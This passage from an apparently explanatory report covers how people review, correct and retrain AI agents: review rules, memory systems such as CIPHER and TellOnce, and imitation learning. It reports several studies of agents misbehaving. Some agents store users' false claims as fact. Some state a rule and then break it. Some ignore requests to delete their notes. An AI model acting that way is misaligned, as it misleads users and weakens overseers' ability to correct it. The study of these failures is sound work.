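A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests that the experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. It reexamined all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave such feedback. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback,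 and with worse results when they didn't.

That makes sense, because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to trust. But the studies differed in other ways too, and according to the reanalysis, experiments that vary the feedback directly are still needed. The programmers who fixed more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results provide a little more evidence that feedback helps.

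### Who does the supervising

In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions by about 235,000 people, users who knew more about the task succeeded more often. Most of the knowledge that mattered was not about programming. A model rated users' expertise by how well they understood the particular job, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce and noticed when it mishandled an unusual case.

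People in software jobs reached verified success, backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in about 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. The gap between novices and intermediate users was much larger, at least 13 points. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

An expert may improve the result by giving clearer instructions, which raises the agent's own accuracy (*a*), by noticing more mistakes (*d*), or by explaining them in a way that leads to a repair (*r*). Anthropic's data can't separate these effects or show that expertise caused the success. Managers did slightly better than software engineers in sessions that produced code, but that may only be because managers were more likely to tell Claude when they were satisfied, which counted as evidence of success.

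The suggestion for the lamp shop is to have someone who understands refunds supervise the refund agent, even if she has never written a program. To test this, the shop could randomly assign similar cases to her or a colleague from the technical department, then compare the final refunds with what its rules required.

### Measuring the agent and the reviewer together

A company can't tell from an agent's benchmark score how much review the agent will need. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose READY, a method that evaluates the agent and its reviewers as one system. It measures how reliable the system is, how much work people have to review and what the system costs.

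The main example is auditing hospital records. An agent might have to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "can't tell", along with its confidence. The hospital needs a rule for which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

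READY finds that rule in three stages. It first runs the agent on a set of cases and determines which attempts succeeded. "Success" can require more than a correct answer, for instance that the agent cited the right evidence. Next, it tries different review rules and picks the cheapest one that reaches a chosen target. In symbols, it looks for the rule π that

minimises *C*(π) subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*

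where *C* is the average cost per case, including people's time, *R* is the share of cases that end in success after any review, and *Y* is the target. Finally, READY tests the chosen rule on new cases. Without that last stage, the hospital might pick a rule that only happened to work well on the first set.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. In a hospital with 1,000 audits a month, that is a difference of 96 reviews a month.

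Two equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review because one better indicates where its mistakes are. Suppose each gets 730 of 1,000 audits right, and a clinician who never errs reviews the 300 answers each agent is least confident in. If the first agent's 300 include 150 of its 270 mistakes, its final accuracy is 88%. If the second agent's 300 include only 90, its final accuracy is 82%, barely better than the 81% expected from reviewing 300 answers at random.

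A company can try many rules on the same saved runs when people review only finished answers, because the review doesn't change what the agent did. If people can step in halfway, the company has to rerun or simulate the job under each rule, since an intervention may change everything after it. READY can also include a limit on severe losses, for work where a few disastrous mistakes don't show up in the average.

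The method relies on assumptions about the reviewers, and its result is only as accurate as those assumptions. If the clinician in the example catches half of the mistakes she is shown rather than all of them, the first agent's final accuracy is 80.5% instead of 88%, even if she never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. A hospital would therefore have to test its own clinicians on cases with known answers before relying on the figure.

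## How can an agent keep to a correction without being retrained?

The shop's employee can add the missing shipping fee to every refund email, but she would save time if the agent stopped leaving it out. One remedy is to train the model on her corrections, which changes its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. A simpler remedy is to leave the weights alone and use software that saves each correction as text, finds it when a similar job comes up and adds it to the prompt.

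A correction stored as text can take effect with the next draft. The employee can read it, and the shop can undo it by deleting a line. Storing corrections this way also costs far less than training a separate model for each employee. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes keeping corrections as text at first and updating the model's weights only after enough have accumulated.

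### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, stated the problem precisely in a protocol called PRELUDE. In round *t*, the user supplies a context, such as a customer's complaint. The agent uses earlier rounds to guess what she wants, puts the guess into words and writes a draft, *y*ₜ. She edits the draft into a final version, *z*ₜ. The cost of the round is the *edit distance* Δ(*y*ₜ, *z*ₜ), the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one to the other. The agent tries to minimise the sum over all rounds:

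total edit cost = Σₜ Δ(*y*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

The protocol assumes that all of a user's edits reflect a preference she could put into words. This preference can depend on the context. For example, she may want informal emails to family and formal ones to colleagues.

Edit distance is easy to collect, because the employee edits the drafts anyway. But it measures how much she changed, and a small change can matter a lot. Correcting $40 to $48 may change a single token, while making a greeting friendlier changes ten. A draft that she approves without reading has an edit distance of zero. Weber and Taneja point out the same weakness in any rule that grants an agent more autonomy as corrections become rarer, since the reviewer may have stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting test cases.

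Gao and colleagues' method for reducing the cost is called CIPHER. Each round goes as follows:

1. The software converts the new context into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then retrieves the *k* most similar earlier contexts, with the preference stored for each.
2. If *k* is more than one, a language model merges these preferences into a single description.
3. The agent writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
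4. The user edits the draft.
5. If she changed little or nothing, the software stores the description it used along with the new context. Otherwise the model compares the two versions, writes a preference that would explain the edit, and the software stores that instead.

The software doesn't prompt the model to explain a draft that the user didn't edit, because the model would infer that the user has no preferences.

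Suppose a customer wants to return an undamaged $40 lamp because its colour doesn't suit her room. With *k* = 3, the software finds the cases of the broken lamp and the cracked teapot, both stored with "include the shipping fee in refunds", and a late delivery stored with "keep apologies short". The agent merges these preferences and offers $48 in a brief email. But the shop doesn't refund shipping when a customer has changed her mind, so the employee corrects the offer to $40. The model might infer "leave out shipping if the goods are undamaged", which the software stores with the case.

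The agent may still get the next undamaged return wrong. If the software retrieves the new case along with two damaged ones, the merged description may lose the exception, because CIPHER prompts for the most common preferences when it merges descriptions. The model could also have inferred only "leave out shipping", which would make the next refund for a broken lamp wrong. The example also goes a little beyond the original method, since Gao and colleagues' prompts covered only writing style and formatting.

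### How much editing CIPHER saved

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 was both the agent and the simulated user. The user had a different preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a playful story for news, and the agent didn't know which kind it had been given. The user rewrote a draft only if it judged that the draft didn't suit the preference.

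CIPHER cut the total amount of editing in the summarising task by 31%, from about 48,000 tokens to 33,000. Its best version cut editing in the email task by 73%, from about 31,000 tokens to 8,400. An agent that received the true preference every time needed 6,600 tokens of edits in summarising and 1,900 in email, so CIPHER achieved a little over a third of the possible reduction in the first task and over three-quarters in the second.

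In summarising, learning one preference for all documents raised the edit cost by 20–35% compared with learning nothing. A style learned for small children doesn't suit notes on an encyclopedia article. Yet the email result is hard to attribute to finding similar cases, because only about a quarter of the retrieved emails were of the same kind as the current one, no better than picking at random among the four kinds. Some of the saving may come from preferences that several kinds of email shared, such as being short and clear.

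The most common failure was misunderstanding what an edit meant. The model often missed that the user wanted short sentences or text that addressed the reader as "you", even when the edits showed it plainly. When three people edited 20 summaries to fit a preference they had been given, they left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. Because the preferences were assigned, this checks the simulated user's editing more than the benefit to real users. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people who worked with an agent that remembered their preferences did become more satisfied from session to session.

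### Finding the right note

An agent can't follow a correction that the software fails to retrieve. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* using preferences for an assistant's behaviour, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. Four simulated users, modelled on television characters, worked with each agent for 99 sessions over four months of story time. They never stated a preference outright but reacted when the agent got it wrong.

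Without memory, the agents chose the preferred behaviour in 49.6% of the final tests, compared with 45.2% expected from random choice. They scored 50% with three systems that retrieved notes by similarity to the user's message, and 59.2% with a plain text file that they read in full. When the researchers put the correct preference into the prompt, the agents chose correctly almost every time.

The retrieval systems mostly found notes on the same topic rather than on how to behave. In the cases Li and colleagues inspected, an applicable preference reached the agent in 7 of 334 tests with retrieval and 60 of 111 with the text file. For example, one user had objected to a reminder the agent sent without being asked. When a similar decision came up, one system retrieved the reminder but not the objection, so the agent chose to send reminders freely.

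Similarly, a search for the shop's notes about lamps may return the notes on every lamp refund but miss the employee's remark about shipping. A shop with thirty rules can avoid this problem by putting all of them in every prompt.

### Having a rule in view and following it

Even when a rule is in the prompt, the agent may not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with records of one programmer's work with coding agents over about two months. They extracted 142 cases in which the programmer had corrected an agent, for example by telling it to clean up its debug files before stopping. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks with 29 preferences to check, removed the preferences from the instructions and built the memories from the other 123 cases. The table gives averages over six models.

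| What the agent had besides the task | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules that applied to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The rules that applied, with explicit conditions and checks during the work | 70.1% |

Giving the agent only the relevant rules worked no better than giving it all of them. Agents often repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they told an agent to hide its reasoning. It selected the right setting, then added a section to its reply giving three reasons for its choice.

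Zhou and colleagues call this the *access–compliance gap*. Their 70.1% is based on one programmer's habits, so another person's rules might be easier or harder to follow. Some of the gain may come from giving the agent explicit criteria that are close to what the test checks. Still, the comparison suggests that a team with its rules already in the prompt will gain more from checking the agent's work against them than from better search.

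### How TellOnce turns a correction into a check

Zhou and colleagues' TellOnce system learns from what users say to a coding agent. A model first checks whether a message might contain a lasting correction, and when unsure it treats the message as if it does. The model then reads the recent conversation to identify what the user rejected, what she still accepts and how broadly the correction applies. Anything the system learns must be supported by an exact quotation from her message.

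A correction's wording usually determines its scope. TellOnce doesn't store "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" because it applies to one job, but "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. If the model can't determine what the user meant, it looks for up to five relevant excerpts from the same session and tries once more. If the correction is still unclear, it doesn't become an active rule.

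A new correction may conflict with an old one, so TellOnce compares it with the existing rules before storing it. It can keep a rule, revise it, replace it, split it or add a new one. An exception stays attached to the rule it limits, and TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back. If the shop's employee said "leave out shipping when the customer has just changed her mind", TellOnce should add an exception to the shipping rule. CIPHER would store a separate preference and rely on the next search and merge to combine the two correctly.

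TellOnce then decides how to check the rule. An ordinary program can check a simple rule that has no exceptions, such as a word limit. If a rule needs interpretation, TellOnce gives it to a language model with a written description of when the rule applies, what evidence the model needs and what counts as a violation. If TellOnce can't build a reliable check for a clear rule, it still shows the rule to the agent as guidance.

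Before using a check, TellOnce tests it on three to nine invented cases. For the shipping rule, these might include:

- a broken $40 lamp with a $48 refund, which follows the rule;
- the same lamp with a $40 refund, which breaks it;
- an undamaged lamp with a $40 refund, to which the rule doesn't apply.

A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the intended labels. TellOnce activates the check only if the two sets of labels match and the check gets every case right. If the check fails, TellOnce can revise it up to three times.

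During later work, the checks can run before an action, after the agent produces a file or before it delivers its answer. A violation can block the action or send the answer back for revision, up to three times in most of the experiments. If a check doesn't have enough evidence, its verdict is "unknown", which doesn't stop the agent. To reach a verdict on the $48 refund, a check would therefore need the order and the complaint as well as the email. The user's current instructions always outrank the stored rules, and the agent can appeal a verdict once per answer.

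Zhou and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The model that matched new corrections to old rules chose the right kind of update in 15 of 16 cases, but it also picked the right rule to update in only 13. Of 12 rules that a check could cover, 8 ended up with a check that passed all its test cases. TellOnce selected 93% of the rules that applied when 47 were stored, but only 80% when 497 were stored. A company that never prunes its rules will eventually have some that the agent doesn't see when it needs them.

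### Results with simulated users

In the main experiment, simulated users with three different sets of preferences corrected agents on one group of tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze everything the agents had learned and gave them new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, a benchmark in which agents answer questions and work on files while new information keeps arriving, and from the travel-planning tasks in another benchmark, MemoryArena. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference. PGMem was the strongest competing memory system.

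| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce, relevant rules as text only | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
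| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce did best in every row. On the travel plans, nearly all of the improvement came from well-written rules, and the checks added at most three points. But on ClawArena, the checks cut violations by another 15 or 16 points for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about 14 points from having the rules in its prompt, compared with 50 for Luna and 45 for Sol.

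The agents followed the users' preferences but completed about as many tasks as before. In a separate test on programming tasks, the simulated user gave feedback on solving the problem rather than on personal taste. Lessons from 60 earlier tasks raised the quality of first answers to new tasks by less than two points. After further conversation about each task, the gain grew to 5.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and shrank to 0.6 for Luna.

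Real users may correct agents differently from simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated-user procedure with 790 moments from five researchers' work. The procedure gave feedback in 95% of the cases where the researcher had done so and gave none in 94% of the others, but its feedback matched the researcher's actual complaint only 67% of the time. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran the model-based checks and judged the final answers, so both the checks and the scores could miss mistakes that it tends to overlook. That would make TellOnce seem better than a person would judge it to be.

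TellOnce also uses extra computing that the researchers didn't match in the competing systems. The plug-ins they released intervene differently from the version they tested. In Claude Code, for instance, when a model-based check finds a violation, the plug-in issues an alert for later guidance instead of triggering an immediate revision.

### Rules that reach too far

Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to refund a regular customer's gift wrapping as a favour. If the agent stores this as a rule, every customer gets free wrapping. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei, tries to prevent such mistakes by sorting corrections into those for the current task, those for a particular kind of situation and those that last. It keeps corrections for the current task out of lasting memory, and stores those for a particular kind of situation with the conditions under which they apply.

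TellOnce did well on this in a controlled test. It rejected all 48 instructions meant for one task, put off a decision on all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied, and accepted 113 of 120 lasting ones. But Zhou and colleagues had written the instructions to a fixed set of patterns, whereas a manager who says "refund the wrapping too" doesn't indicate whether that applies to one refund or to all later ones.

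One safeguard is to wait for more evidence. The assistant in *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) adds an inferred preference only when several sessions consistently support it, and it doesn't automatically restore one the user has rejected. Waiting protects the shop from free gift wrapping, but the employee may have to correct the shipping fee three times before the agent learns it. The agent could instead ask her "Always, or just this time?", which she could answer with one click. That seems worthwhile for any rule that involves money.

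An agent can also apply a lasting rule in the wrong setting. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one user asked the agent to handle one task at a time in a personal session. The agent saved this under a general heading and later applied it at work, where the user wanted something else. When preferences differed between work and home, agents with the text file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory, even though the file helped most overall. Saving the setting with each correction, such as "returns" or "damaged goods", could help the agent keep them apart.

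### Rules that go out of date

A correct rule can become wrong without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day, then months later mentions that he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but the assistant shouldn't suggest a cycle route for that week.

They built 400 such cases and asked three questions about each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. In cases where old and new information concerned the same fact, such as the user's home town, it recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked directly. When a question was based on the old fact, it objected only 30% of the time. An employee makes this kind of request by writing "send the usual $48 refund" after the shop has introduced free delivery.

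Retrieving the new information didn't solve the problem either. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new fact in 77.5% of the cases where the question mentioned the old one. But it usually ranked the old fact first, because that fact resembled the question more closely. When LightMem stored the new fact, it found the conflicting old note in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update.

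Chao and colleagues therefore built a system that reviews old notes whenever a new one arrives and marks each old note as current, outdated or uncertain. It also checks notes that the change might affect indirectly. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The same team designed the test and the remedy, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The system was much better at rejecting false assumptions than at using the new facts unprompted, which it did in 32–43% of cases.

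Outdated notes can still be useful as history. *PACMI* (2026) recommends keeping them as records and tracking which notes depend on which facts. The shop may need the old shipping rule to settle a complaint about an order from last year.

The wording of a rule affects how long it stays correct. "Refund $48 for a broken lamp" becomes wrong as soon as the price of the lamp or the delivery charge changes. "If goods arrive damaged, refund everything the customer paid, including shipping" stays correct after either change. This is another reason to ask the employee why she made an edit before storing it.

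### False claims in the agent's notes

The employee can decide how the shop writes its emails, but her claims about teapots may be wrong. Suppose she tells the agent that a certain brand of teapot cracks only when customers misuse it. If the agent records this as fact, it may refuse refunds for months to people whose teapots arrived broken.

Language models' tendency to agree with their users is called *sycophancy*. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied *persistent sycophancy*, where the agreement ends up in an agent's notes. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and asks for a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this to the user's profile. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent advises the client to catalogue every item.

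Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks of this kind with each of 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. The user made a claim in one conversation, and the agent answered three questions in a fresh one. Only the notes the agent had chosen to write carried over. Another model judged whether the later answers relied on the claim, for instance by agreeing with it or treating it as fact. On average across these measures, the answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where the agent had not.

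The agent may already have been more inclined to agree in the runs with a saved claim, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. Newer models relied on the claims less often, but their rate still rose from 16.8% without a saved note to 40.8% with one.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact about the user. In 25%, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims that the user presented as a procedure for future tasks, but only 7% of the same claims when the user presented them as a personal opinion.

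Some of these failures are debatable. For half the tasks, the "right" view was the top comment on an online advice forum. A consultant who has her own archiving method might also want the agent to use it with clients. The benchmark is a more reliable measure of how far a user's claims spread than of how many of them are false.

The researchers then tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often the model's answers on the same subject still relied on the claim after two turns of correction.

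| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the agent to change the note worked better than taking back the claim in conversation. The differences look small partly because this model had saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so most runs had no note to correct. A strong instruction not to save such claims worked about as well as editing the notes afterwards.

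Treating every note as unverified worked best, but it could weaken legitimate rules, such as the one about shipping. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much useful personalisation remains. A more selective approach is to store facts with their source and date, such as "Maria said in May that these teapots crack only through misuse; not checked", and to reserve firm wording for rules the employee has authority to set.

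The agents also often failed to correct or delete their own notes when asked. After two turns of such requests, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still there, although later answers relied on them less. An employee who wants a claim gone is therefore better off deleting the line from the memory file herself.

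## How are corrections used to train the model itself?

Training on corrections changes the model's weights, so the lesson takes up no room in the prompt and doesn't depend on a search finding the right note. But people can't read or delete the lesson the way they can with a stored note.

The simplest kind of training is *imitation learning*. Developers record what an expert did in many situations and adjust the model until it does the same. Suppose the lamp shop records its employee handling 500 complaints and trains the agent to copy her. She always opens the right order, so none of the recordings shows what to do after opening the wrong one. If the agent opens a wrong order, it will probably make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

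### How small errors add up

Robotics researchers worked out how much damage this drift can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start with an agent that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations the expert gets into. Over a job of *T* steps, it makes an average of ε*T* such departures, and in the worst case each one spoils up to *T* steps. If every spoiled step costs at most 1, copying can therefore add up to

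ε*T* × *T* = ε*T*²

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 50, the agent makes 0.05 departures per job on average, and the bound is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 spoiled steps.

If the agent has the same error rate in the situations it gets into by itself, including those that follow its own mistakes, the bound becomes *u*ε*T*. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If *u* is 1, the bound is 0.05, one-fiftieth of the earlier figure.

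The improvement depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. An agent that has opened the wrong order can close it, so *u* is small. If it has sent money to the wrong customer, the rest of the job may fail even if the expert takes over. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. The two error rates may also differ, since it is harder to be right 99.9% of the time in messy situations than in the tidy ones an expert creates. Still, the figure of 2.5 isn't wildly pessimistic. Ross and colleagues cite a known example in which errors accumulate quadratically, and its formula gives about 1.2 mistakes for these values.

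Their method for getting the lower bound is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the agent on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the agent do the job and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier examples and train the agent again.
5. Repeat, and keep the version that does best in a separate test.

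The guarantee for this procedure adds a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the job, so it is more informative for long jobs than for a 50-step job. The guarantee also depends on how low an error rate the model can reach in the situations it encounters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that the guarantee doesn't ensure a given performance from a given amount of data.

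Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. An agent that copied a human driver didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, an agent that copied an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free.

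Language-model agents drift in the same way. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that a coding agent's runs grew less like a stronger model's as the job went on. To collect better training examples, they let the weaker agent start each job, then handed the job to the stronger model at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the weaker agent spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs that passed the software's tests and trained the agent on the stronger model's part of each. It fixed 13–14% more bugs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, than an agent trained on the stronger model's complete runs.

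Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original method in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Their teacher model took many of the turns at first and fewer later, but it labelled every turn, including those it did not take. An agent with 8 billion parameters trained this way fixed 29.8% of the bugs in the same benchmark, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best of three other training methods.

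The expert in both studies was a model, which can label thousands of steps. If the shop's employee had to label every step of 100 jobs with 50 steps each, she would write 5,000 labels, which would take about 42 hours at half a minute each.

### Learning from takeovers

A person can save most of that effort by labelling only the steps where she takes over. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed this method, *HG-DAgger* ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), for self-driving cars. The car drives until the human supervisor thinks it has become unsafe. She then takes the wheel, steers the car back to safety and returns control. Only her driving during the takeover becomes training data.

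Besides saving work, this gives better labels. In ordinary DAgger, the car may not respond when the driver turns the wheel, because the software is only recording what she would have done, and people steer badly without feedback. In a simulation where the car had to weave between parked vehicles, the human-gated version learned faster than DAgger and had fewer collisions. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the software was in control more often, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels had deteriorated.

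They also warn that the method doesn't suit jobs in which a person can't quickly recognise danger and react. That is a serious limitation for office agents, because a supervisor who misses a mistake provides no correction to learn from, and Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

HG-DAgger ignores the stretches in which the human does nothing, although they contain information too. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat inaction as a sign that the robot is doing well enough. Their software sorts each drive into three kinds of example:

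- The robot's actions well before a takeover count as good enough, even if the expert would have acted differently.
- Its last actions before the takeover count as bad.
- The expert's own actions during the takeover are examples to copy.

With these rules, a robot car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. In the shop, the same approach would mark an email as good enough if the employee sent it unchanged, and would mark the steps that led to a rejected refund as bad. But someone has to decide how many steps before the rejection to mark. If the agent misread the order at step 3 and the employee rejected the refund at step 12, marking only the last few steps would miss the cause.

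How much does silence show? Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, answer with a model of the supervisor's decision. She compares the action she would take with what she expects the robot to do, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort:

chance of stepping in = Φ(benefit − *c*)

The *benefit* is how much better she thinks her own action would be, *c* is the effort of intervening, and Φ turns the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the benefit is 1, she steps in 69% of the time when the effort is 0.5, but only 16% of the time when it is 2. In the second case, her silence is weak evidence about the robot's action, because she would usually stay silent anyway. In four simulated tasks with 15 training runs each, software that used this model matched or beat every method it was compared with. The supervisors were simulated too, and their decisions followed the same formula,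 which gave the method an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

A supervisor may also recognise trouble without knowing how to fix it. *RLIF* (2023) uses the decision to intervene as the training signal. The robot receives a penalty whenever a person steps in and learns to avoid the situations that lead to it, so it can learn to perform better than the person's own corrections. This would suit an employee who can tell that a reply will anger a customer but can't write a better one. But the robot has to find the better action by trial and error, and an agent shouldn't experiment with real refunds.

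### What an edit adds to a ranking

The best-known way to train language models on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers. In the original method, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. A later method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains on the pairs without a second model. RLHF helped turn models that merely continued text into useful assistants, but Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a preference label is only a single bit of information, which doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it.

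Two separately written refund emails may differ in their greeting, length, tone and amount. If the employee prefers the second, the training software can't determine which difference mattered. When she corrects an email by changing only $40 to $48, the two versions differ only in the amount. She has to correct the email anyway, so the shop doesn't have to pay anyone to compare answers.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on a user's edit of its output. The first trains the model to write the user's final version. The second trains it on the two versions as a ranked pair, with the user's ranked higher. The third trains it to reduce the amount of editing.

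Each has a different weakness. Copying the final version works well if she fixes everything, but if she corrects the amount and leaves a clumsy greeting because she is in a hurry, the model learns the greeting too. DPO avoids most of that problem. It maximises

log σ(*β* × (*g*_final − *g*_draft))

where *g* is how much training has raised the log-probability of each version, *β* sets how strongly the model reacts, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The greeting comes before the edit and is identical in both versions, so its contribution cancels out. DPO therefore needs only for the edit to be an improvement. But it rewards the gap between the versions, and the model can widen that gap without becoming good at writing either of them.

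Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on the summaries and emails that Gao and colleagues had used for CIPHER. A simulated user with hidden preferences edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails by Llama 3.1 8B. It applied all its preferences to each draft in one version of the test and only some of them in the other, like a person who fixes only the worst problems. The table shows how much editing the trained models' new drafts needed, as a fraction of the draft's length.

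| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the final version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training the model to copy the user's corrected summaries halved the editing its summaries needed when the user had fixed everything, but hardly helped when the user had made only partial edits. DPO worked better than copying with partial edits, but with full edits it produced summaries that needed more editing than before training. Some DPO-trained models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring, so the figures understate how much editing the raw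 drafts needed.

Combining the two methods worked best for summaries but didn't improve emails after partial edits. The approach in the last row is safer. The software tries all three trained models on new work, records how much the user edits each one's drafts and increasingly uses the one that needs the least editing. This approach wasn't the best in any column, but it was always close. A shop could do the same, since it doesn't know in advance how thoroughly its employees edit. The experiment didn't include real users or the third method, training on the amount of editing.

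### Learning from the user's next message

Many corrections arrive as a reply, such as "you left out the shipping fee". A model can usually revise its answer after such a reply. However, Song and colleagues found that ordinary training over several turns improved second attempts but hardly improved first attempts. They therefore trained the model to produce its revised answer from the original request, without the feedback.

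Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't need a revised answer. Their software takes the answer the model has already given and calculates the probability of each token twice. The first time, the prompt contains only the conversation up to that point. The second time, it also contains the user's next message, labelled as a message from the future that should guide the answer. The training signal for each token is

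log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the agent wrote "I can refund $40" and the employee replied that it had left out the shipping fee. The token "40" had a probability of 0.40 when the agent wrote it, but only 0.10 when the model recalculates it with her reply in the prompt. Its signal is log(0.10 ÷ 0.40), or about −1.39, so training makes "40" less likely in similar situations. If the probability of "refund" rises from 0.50 to 0.55, its signal is about +0.10, and training makes it slightly more likely. The method is called *self-distillation* because the same model, with the reply in its prompt, serves as the teacher.

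The signal depends on how well the model understands the reply. It also acts only on the tokens in the answer, so when "40" loses probability, the missing "48" gets a share of it, but so do "45" and "50". When the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing. In one example, a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", and the signal stayed close to zero throughout.

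Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations in which users had reacted to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training for two of the models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general quality of answers | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval, following explicit instructions | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
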